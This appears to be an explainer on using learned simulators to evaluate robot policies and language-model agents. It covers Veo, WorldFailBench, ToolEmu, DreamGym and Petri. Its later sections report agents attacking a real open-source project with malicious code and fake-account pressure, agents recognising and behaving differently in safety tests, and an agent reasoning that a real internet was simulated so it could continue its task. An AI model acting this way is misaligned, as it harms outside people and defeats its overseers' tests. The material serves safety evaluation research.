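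Rahtz and colleagues used two checks that catch some of these mistakes. They compared the simulator's predictions with recordings left out of training, where the error was about twice as large as on the training recordings. They also moved through the simulator with a keyboard to try things the recordings might not contain, such as walking off the edge backwards. This can expose a bad simulator, but it doesn't measure how often a particular policy would cause an accident.

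To support a decision to deploy, engineers have to show four things:

- The simulator ranks policies correctly, so that the policy with the better simulated results also does better in reality.
- Its failure rates are right in absolute terms. If the robot falls in 1% of simulated runs, it should fall in about 1% of real ones.
- Policies fail for the right reasons. A robot that really falls because it brakes too late should not fail in the simulator because it can't find the charger.
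- Rare hazards lead to the same harm as they would in reality, for example when a person steps out from behind a door.

### How a prediction error becomes an unsafe action

*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Yu and co-authors, traces errors through six stages: the data and sensor readings, the model's internal state and memory, its predictions, the scoring and choice of plans, the robot's movements, and the feedback that shapes later decisions and training. In the survey's example, a robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden from view. The model's internal state loses the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path. The planner picks that path, and a delay in carrying out the plan leaves too little time to stop.

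The error would have done no harm if the planner had chosen another route. The survey therefore defines a *decision-critical error* as one that changes a safety-relevant choice, such as which plans count as feasible, which plan looks safest or which action the robot takes. Simulator A's error of 0.2 is decision-critical because the simulator predicts a safe stop where the robot would fall. Simulator B's errors of 0.5 are larger but not decision-critical, because the robot is safe whether it stops at 2.5 or 3.5.

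The survey also separates four levels of evidence. Model-level evidence concerns the predictions, and planning-level evidence concerns the plans chosen with them. Behaviour-level evidence covers what the robot did, including collisions and near misses. Operational evidence covers safety over time, such as whether an update brought back an old fault and how quickly operators noticed. Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the next, and the survey found few studies that trace an error from prediction to consequence.

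An attacker can also tamper with a learned simulator by altering its training data, so a reviewer should ask where the recordings came from.

### The Veo robotics evaluation

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, published in December 2025, compares a learned simulator with more than 1,600 real trials. The paper covers eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting grapes into one compartment of a box and putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag.

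The Gemini Robotics Team created 80 combinations of scene and instruction by varying the objects' positions, the clutter, the background and the instructions, some of which had typos or were in Spanish. For each combination, the simulator started from the real robot's first camera images and generated eight seconds of video while the policy reacted to the generated images. People then marked each video as a success or a failure.

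In these familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. The main measure of ranking was the mean maximum rank violation, which Jain and colleagues also used for PolaRiS. With n policies and real success rates R, it is

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Take three policies that really succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time, and a simulator that gives them 35%, 40% and 10%. It has reversed the first two, whose real rates differ by 0.1. Each of them therefore scores 0.1, the third scores 0, and the average is 0.07. Reversing the second and third policies instead would give 0.27, because mistaking a bad policy for a good one is a bigger error.

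The simulated rates in this example are about half the real ones or less, but that does not affect the MMRV. The Veo simulator also underestimated success rates, in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

The team used an image editor to create the unfamiliar scenes, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. The editor changed only the overhead camera view, and a second version of Veo generated the other three views. The team then recreated the scenes with real objects as closely as it could.

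For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would affect its performance least, the cloth more and the new object most. These predictions agreed with the real trials, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. The team also compared five policies under each kind of change. Predictions correlated strongly with the real results for the cloth and the toys, but the policies were harder to compare on new objects because they all did badly.

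In the videos, many of the failures with new objects seemed to happen because the policy went for a more familiar object. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it went for a banana. Engineers could use findings like this to decide what training data to collect next, but the team doesn't report how often the real robot failed for the same reason.

### Testing for danger in the Veo simulator

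The team also used the simulator for *red teaming*, a deliberate search for unsafe behaviour. It generated pairs of scenes and requests, and another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, filtered them. Each scene had to contain a hazard apparent only from the picture and the request together, and had to leave something unclear, such as which of several bottles to pick up or how to move near a person. The team left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can refuse those without a simulation.

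In one scene, the request was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the simulated gripper touched a person's hand as it reached the block. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe way when the team repeated this scene, and the one with the laptop and scissors, using real props.

These two cases are good evidence that the simulator can find real dangers. The false-alarm rate is unknown because the team doesn't report how many scenarios it tested or how many predicted dangers did not occur on the robot. There is even less evidence about missed dangers, since the team doesn't report replaying on the robot any of the scenes that looked safe in the simulator.

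Because the simulator underestimates how often the robot succeeds, an engineer who trusts it will be too cautious about the robot failing at its task. But the engineer may also underestimate the risk of accidents that happen only when the robot succeeds. If the simulated gripper slips off the laptop's lid, the scissors do no damage, so a simulator that shows too many slips makes this accident look rarer than it is.

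The team lists other limitations. Contact with small objects is still hard to simulate. The videos last only eight seconds, and the team describes consistent video of a minute or more as a goal for later work. People scored every video, which limits how many runs can be evaluated. The team recommends combining large-scale simulation with careful, small-scale tests on hardware.

### How a good ranking can hide a danger

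Rankings usually rest on task success, which counts a harmless failure and a harmful one in the same way. Here is an invented example with three policies for the platform robot:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real falls | Simulated falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 80% | 6% | 0% |
| Medium | 70% | 60% | 1% | 0% |
| Slow | 50% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The simulator ranks the policies perfectly, with an MMRV of 0 and a correlation of 1 between its success rates and the real ones. But it shows every failure as the robot running out of time, while in reality the fast policy falls off the platform in 6% of runs. An engineer who used this simulator to choose a policy would pick the most dangerous one and expect no falls.

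To expose the problem, the engineer would have to compare the falls themselves, or at least look at why runs failed, rather than run more success trials.

### WorldFailBench

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang et al., October 2026) makes this kind of comparison for seven learned simulators. Its three parts test whether policies fail in the simulator for the same reasons, at the same stage of the task, and under the same changes to the scene as in a reference environment. In one illustration, the real robot picks up a cloth and drops it, while the simulated robot tries to pick up the basket. Both runs count as failures, but the first calls for a better grip and the second for better understanding of the task.

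The main results use RoboTwin, a hand-built simulator with two-armed robots, as the reference. Zhang and colleagues ran each of five policies 50 times on each of 20 tasks, or 5,000 runs, and repeated the runs in the learned simulators. People labelled the cause and stage of every failure. The researchers also repeated the RoboTwin runs from the same starting scenes to see how much results vary by chance.

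For the test of scene changes, they moved, turned or resized an object in small steps. They picked 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured the reference rates again with new random seeds so that lucky runs would not exaggerate the differences. The learned simulators had to predict which condition was worse:

| Measure | RoboTwin run again | Best learned simulator | Worst learned simulator |
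|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of policies' success rates | 0.942 | 0.597 | −0.307 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6.1 points | 15.9 points | 33.5 points |
| Correlation of how often policies fail at each stage | 0.903 | 0.095 | −0.123 |
| Correct direction when an object moves | 100% | 68.5% | 49.1% |
| Correct direction when an object turns | 95% | 59.0% | 25.6% |
| Correct direction when an object changes size | 100% | 75.8% | 28.8% |

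The simulators' errors were much larger than chance variation on every measure. A reviewer who chose among the seven simulators by their correlation for policies' success rates would have picked DW05, but its correlation for the stage of failure was only 0.052, and it was the worst at predicting the effect of an object's size.

A simulator that gets the stage of failure wrong could lead engineers to work on the wrong problem. In one task, a policy called FastWAM controlled a robot arranging blocks by size. In the reference runs, 66% failed while the robot was grasping the small block, and 16% failed while it was placing a block. In the DreamDojo simulator, 6% failed at grasping the small block and 46% at placing a block. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would have spent time on placing blocks when the main problem was grasping them.

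These results seem to conflict with those of Jeon and colleagues, whose learned simulator had a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard. However, their simulator was not among the seven, and WorldFailBench calculates a correlation for each task before averaging. A leaderboard combines many tasks, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The correlations for individual tasks are more relevant to a decision about one task in one building.

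WorldFailBench is itself limited because most of its reference runs took place in hand-built simulators, and its real-world part has only two tasks on a humanoid robot, with 400 runs. Its pairs of conditions come from places where success drops sharply. Safety reviewers need to know about such drops, but the simulators' errors there will be larger than in ordinary scenes. The benchmark also counts a prediction of no difference as a wrong direction, which lowers the scores of simulators in which a policy nearly always fails.

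### The arithmetic of rare accidents

Real trials avoid the simulator's errors, but they can't easily show that an accident is rare. If the true accident rate is p, the chance of seeing no accident in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Real trials without an accident | Upper bound on the accident rate |
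|---|---|
| 80 | about 3.7% |
| 1,600 | about 0.19% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% |

Even 1,600 accident-free trials, roughly the number of trials in the Veo evaluation, would therefore be consistent with a true rate of about one accident in 530 tasks. At that rate, a robot that did 100 tasks a day would have an accident about every five days. A single accident in n trials raises the upper bound on the accident rate to about 4.7/n, or 0.3% for 1,600 trials.

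The Veo trials don't support even the 0.19% bound for any one policy, because the team divided them among eight policies and scored success instead of harm. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the robot's future work. Trials at a few laboratory tables are weak evidence of how safely a robot would act in a kitchen with a toddler.

Millions of simulated trials can be run, but more trials only give a more precise estimate of the accident rate in the simulator, which may differ from the real rate. Suppose the platform robot falls in 0.5% of real runs, and the simulator reproduces only one fall in ten, so the simulated rate is 0.05%. After 10,000 simulated runs, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.022 percentage points. After a million runs it is about 0.0022 points, but the estimate is still about 0.45 points too low.

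Engineers can use matched real trials to correct some of this bias. For example, a policy might succeed in 40% of 10,000 simulated scenes. If it succeeds 18 percentage points more often in reality than in simulation across 80 scenes run in both, a better estimate of its real success rate is 58%. The correction is only as precise as 80 trials allow. It hardly helps with rare accidents, because the 80 pairs will probably contain none, and the measured difference will then be zero even if the simulator's accident rate is wrong.

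A more useful approach is to split the risk into two parts:

accident rate = rate of the hazard × chance of an accident when the hazard occurs

If a person steps out in front of the robot once in 10,000 runs, waiting for it to happen would take far too long. Engineers could instead stage it 300 times with a padded dummy. If the robot never hits the dummy, the chance of a collision when someone steps out is below about 1%, so such collisions happen in fewer than about one in a million runs. The simulator can help engineers choose which hazards to stage, but the evidence comes from the real trials. The estimate holds only if the dummy moves like a person and the figure of one in 10,000 is right, and the method covers only hazards that someone has thought of.

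### Waymo's recall over construction zones

In spring 2026, some of Waymo's driverless cars drove into closed freeway construction zones. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published the company's account as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its operations responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 driving systems capable of driverless freeway travel. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

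According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. These causes need different repairs, and the update addressed both. The update also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

The filing doesn't mention simulation, so it doesn't show that Waymo's simulator failed. Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo didn't simulate these closures, simulated them and saw the cars behave correctly, or found the problem in simulation and misjudged how serious it was.

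The recall does show that a company with a strong simulator and a great deal of real driving can still miss a hazard as ordinary as road works, which are far more common than the tornadoes and elephants in Waymo's announcement of its World Model. Cars can also mishandle a hazard that the simulator is able to generate. The announcement included a flooded cul-de-sac, and three months later Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) because its cars might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads.

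### Rules on simulation evidence

Regulators have started to ask for evidence about the simulator as well as its results. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria and that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring the vehicles after deployment.

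*ADS* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes an amendment proposed the same month that would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. UN News expected the global rules to enter into force in about a month, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official told AFP he expected January 2027. The EU already had rules for approving fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, with criteria for judging manufacturers' virtual test results.

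These rules cover road vehicles, but a reviewer of a household robot could ask for the same kind of document. A written list of the situations the simulator can't handle is often more useful than a high correlation, because the reviewer can use it to decide which real tests to request.

### A checklist for reviewers

A simulator that does well only on the ranking question below can still help engineers choose which policy to test on hardware. To support a decision to deploy a policy near people, it must also do well on the other questions.

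1. What decision will the results support, and what accident rate would be acceptable? The team should write down both before it runs the tests.
2. Did the team run the same policies in matching real and simulated scenes? It should say how many runs there were and how it chose the scenes.
3. Does the simulator rank policies correctly on each task, as well as on average?
4. How do simulated rates of harm compare with real ones? Success rates can't answer this.
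5. Do policies fail for the same reasons and at the same stage? People should compare a sample of failures, and the team should repeat some reference runs to measure chance variation.
6. What happens when one thing in the scene changes slightly, such as the angle of a bottle? The simulator should show the drop in success at about the right point and of about the right size.
7. If the simulator receives the actions that led to a known accident, does it show the accident? Staged accidents with harmless props will do if there are no records.
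8. Did the team replay any runs that looked safe, as well as those that looked dangerous?
9. How many accident-free trials were real? The 3/n bound applies to those, and only if they were independent and resembled the robot's future work.
10. Did the simulator and the policy learn from the same recordings? If so, both may be wrong about the same situations.
11. Do the results apply to the current versions of the policy and the simulator? An update to either one means repeating at least some of the tests.
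12. Who will notice the first unexpected accident or near miss after deployment, and can that person stop the robots the same day?

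## Simulated environments for agents that use computers and language

A language model can also act as an agent, by sending email, running code or browsing the web. It acts by writing text, and its mistakes can include deleting a folder or paying the wrong person. Engineers who want it to make these mistakes harmlessly face the same choice as with robots. They can build a *sandbox* by hand (an isolated computer with working programs, copies of websites and invented accounts), or they can have a second language model simulate the tools, websites and people.

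Suppose someone asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent issues the command `du -sh /home/maria/*`, which lists the size of each folder. There is no such computer, so the simulating model makes up a result:

```
212M  /home/maria/invoices
4.1G  /home/maria/photos
38G   /home/maria/old_backup
```

The agent then runs `rm -r /home/maria/old_backup`, and the simulating model returns no output, because `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds. If the scenario specifies that this folder held Maria's only copy of her thesis, the agent has made a serious mistake, but no real file has been deleted.

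The simulating model is a learned simulator, though it usually wasn't trained on this particular environment and relies on the manuals, terminal logs and emails in its general training data. In a sandbox, a deleted folder is gone, and the next listing leaves it out. A language model has to infer that from the text so far and may list the folder again by mistake. It also has to predict a program's output instead of running the program. But someone has to install every program in a sandbox and fill every inbox, and the sandbox contains no people. A language model can play a colleague who replies to the agent's email and asks where the backup went.

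### ToolEmu

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) first proposed simulating tools with a language model as a way to find risks. In its system, ToolEmu, engineers describe a tool in words instead of programming it. GPT-4 receives the description, the agent's command and the earlier steps, and writes what the tool would return. An adversarial version also receives a note about what could go wrong and arranges events to make that more likely. Another copy of GPT-4 then reads the transcript and scores how safely the agent acted.

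The ToolEmu researchers wrote 144 test cases using 36 sets of tools. The requests left out important details, so the safe course was often to check before acting. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu reported would also be failures in the real world. The researchers tried to reproduce seven severe failures on a real computer terminal and succeeded with six. This took eight hours, compared with less than 15 minutes in simulation.

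In ToolEmu's tests, even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, according to the automatic scorer. The tests put agents from 2023 in situations chosen to be risky, so this figure doesn't estimate how often accidents happen in ordinary use. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures found with ToolEmu would be valid failures in the real world, but that percentage doesn't account for dangers ToolEmu missed.

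### Training on simulated experience

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to train agents. Real websites are slow and hard to reset, and some actions on them, such as deleting an item, are irreversible. The paper's system, DreamGym, therefore replaces the website with a fine-tuned language model, which had 8 billion parameters in the main experiments.

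DreamGym's researchers trained its model on recorded steps from public benchmarks, after another model had annotated each step with an explanation of why the action led to the next state. DreamGym's model writes a similar explanation before it predicts what the agent will see. Its input includes the task, the history and similar steps from a store of past experience. It describes a web page as a short list of elements, without the raw code. When the researchers removed the explanations, agents' average success rate fell from 63.9% to 55.8% on one benchmark and from 13.3% to 7.3% on another.

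The model also invents new tasks by varying old ones. To choose which tasks to vary, DreamGym calculates the variance of the rewards r over n attempts:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²

The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and r̄ is the average reward. V is highest, at 0.25, when four of eight attempts succeed. It is 0.11 when one succeeds and 0 when all eight succeed or all eight fail. Policies trained in Prophet couldn't learn from attempts that all received the same reward either.

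The table shows success rates for one of the three agents that Chen and colleagues trained. WebShop is an online shop, ALFWorld is a set of household tasks, and WebArena-Lite imitates ordinary websites.

| Training | Real steps used to train the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 20,000 | 35.1% | 68.0% | 5.5% |
| Practice in the benchmark itself | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
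| Practice in DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then the benchmark | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

The figure of zero doesn't include the recorded steps used to train DreamGym's model. People built the "real" benchmarks by hand, so the comparison is between a learned simulator and hand-built ones.

Across three agents and two algorithms, training in DreamGym gave results about 1 to 9 points lower than training in the benchmark itself in all six ALFWorld comparisons and four of the six WebShop ones. Chen and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the results when they describe DreamGym as matching training in the benchmarks. After a short further period of training in the benchmark, the DreamGym agents did better than agents trained only in the benchmark in nine of the twelve comparisons.

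DreamGym did better in all six WebArena-Lite comparisons, but success rates were low throughout. The paper's text gives success rates above 30%, whereas its table gives 9.1 to 14.5%, so the 30% makes sense only as a relative gain. An improvement from 7.3% to 13.3% on WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks means completing 22 tasks instead of 12.

Related systems include WebDreamer and WebEvolver, which predict how websites respond so that agents can plan or train, and UI-Simulator, which generates examples for agents to copy. Chen and colleagues consider UI-Simulator the closest to their own, but say experts have to adapt it to each environment.

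DreamGym lets an agent practise without harming a real website, but like Prophet it rewards only task success, so an agent that placed the right order and also deleted someone else's would still get a reward of 1. Engineers would have to add a penalty for harm, as SafeDreamer does, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Searching for dangers without gradients

Engineers generally can't use the gradient search described earlier on these agents. Text is discrete, so they can't make the word "delete" 1% more like "archive" and measure the effect on a danger score. Companies also keep the weights of many leading models private, so outsiders can't compute gradients through them. Researchers instead have another model propose a scenario, read what the agent did, and revise the scenario.

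In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests an agent in situations simulated by a language model. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation or behaviour to test. An *auditor* model turns it into a scenario, plays the user, invents tools and writes their results. If the agent's response reveals nothing useful, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try something else. A *judge* model then scores the transcripts so people can read the most worrying ones first. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every one of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

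A gradient shows how to change every action at once, whereas the auditor has to guess from the transcript which change would help. But the auditor can make large changes that still make sense, such as moving a scenario from a hospital to a bank. Neither method gives an upper bound on the accident rate when it finds nothing.

In a pilot with 14 models and 111 seed instructions, some agents tried to report wrongdoing at fictional companies to outsiders. When the researchers removed one feature of the scenario at a time, agents did this less often if their instructions gave them less freedom to act alone or if the company's leaders were not involved. Some agents tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that they may have followed familiar story patterns more than they tried to reduce harm. If so, a scenario that reads like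 a story may produce behaviour that would be rarer in an ordinary office.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested agents in a hand-built sandbox connected to the internet. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI allowed internet access so that it could measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable attacker would have. It had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

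According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it noted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented harm.

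Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents went beyond the test in other runs where the instructions were correct. The report adds that AISI no longer allows internet access by default.

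Disconnecting the sandbox would have prevented the incident, but the test would then have had no maintainer in it and would not have shown how Mythos 5 treats one. A language model can instead simulate the maintainer and the rest of the internet, so nothing the agent does reaches real people. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way before the model's release and described the test in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

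AISI also replayed the incident in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) started from a summary of the agent's work just before it submitted the malicious code, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns while a language model wrote the tool results. This is similar to starting a robot's imagined rollout from a recorded image.

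Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with 16 pieces of added evidence. When the researchers instead asked it about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 in 25. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. How much their answers and actions differed depended on the wording of the question, but the result is still a good reason to test agents in simulations instead of only questioning them.

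### Agents that recognise a simulation

The main limitation of these simulations is that the agent may notice it is in one. In one run, Anthropic's Opus 5 considered checking whether a website's security certificate was cryptographically valid. A simulator that only generates plausible text could not easily produce a valid certificate.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured this in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They counted how often each agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and how often its written reasoning stated that the tool results were made up:

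| Agent | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were made up |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the agent usually stated, correctly, that its tool results were made up. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, but it might not attack a real project. The researchers therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay experiments.

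Results of zero attacks also need careful interpretation. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is more reassuring. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in a safety test, and the researchers could not tell whether these models had become safer or just better at recognising the test.

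The two kinds of recognition can bias the results in opposite directions. An agent that treats its targets as fictional may attack more than it would in reality, while an agent that recognises a safety test may behave better. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in only 2% of them.

An agent's reasoning is only a partial measure of whether it recognizes a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a safety test in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a safety test 45% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct method, which trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. In all six models studied, the classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is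 chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents act differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are being tested. But Järviniemi and colleagues read transcripts of the replayed incident and found that agents that suspected a safety test generally did not attack. Recognition may matter more in some tasks than in others, so a reviewer probably has to check its effect in each test.

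### Making simulations more realistic

Some clues that a scenario is a test can be avoided, such as tools that contradict each other or an overly obvious temptation. Others are necessary to the test itself, since a scenario can't show whether an agent would misuse a password unless the agent has one.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two attempts to remove the avoidable ones. A second model checks each of the auditor's messages and asks for a rewrite of any that seem implausible, which has much the same purpose as ReQueST's penalty on unlikely trajectories. Researchers also added background detail to the seed instructions so that the auditor had less to invent. With both changes, Claude models said they were being tested less often, by a median of 47.3%. In the example above, a cut of that size would reduce recognition from 80% to 42% and raise the measured rate of misbehaviour from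 2% to 5.8%, still well below the true 10%.

As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they missed or ignored temptations that now came later, among routine material. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the agent never reached the dangerous situation.

Another approach is to build simulations with material from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code from deployed coding agents. The *realism win rate*, which reflects how hard it is to tell a simulated transcript from a real one, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would presumably mean that the two were indistinguishable. The rate at which agents cheated on their tasks did not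 change significantly, so recognising the simulation may not have been affecting that behaviour much.

### Agents that take the real world for a simulation

An agent can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that the internet it had reached was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. Separate copies of the model that saw the same tool results without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret them as real, so Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

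The company then recreated parts of the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the agent has recognised the simulation, because an agent that can mistake the real internet for a simulation may misbehave there too.

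Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted these incidents. None of its simulated cybersecurity exercises had included both mixed signs about whether the environment was real and a task with no permitted solution. The company has since added such tests, but expects its test suite to have other gaps.
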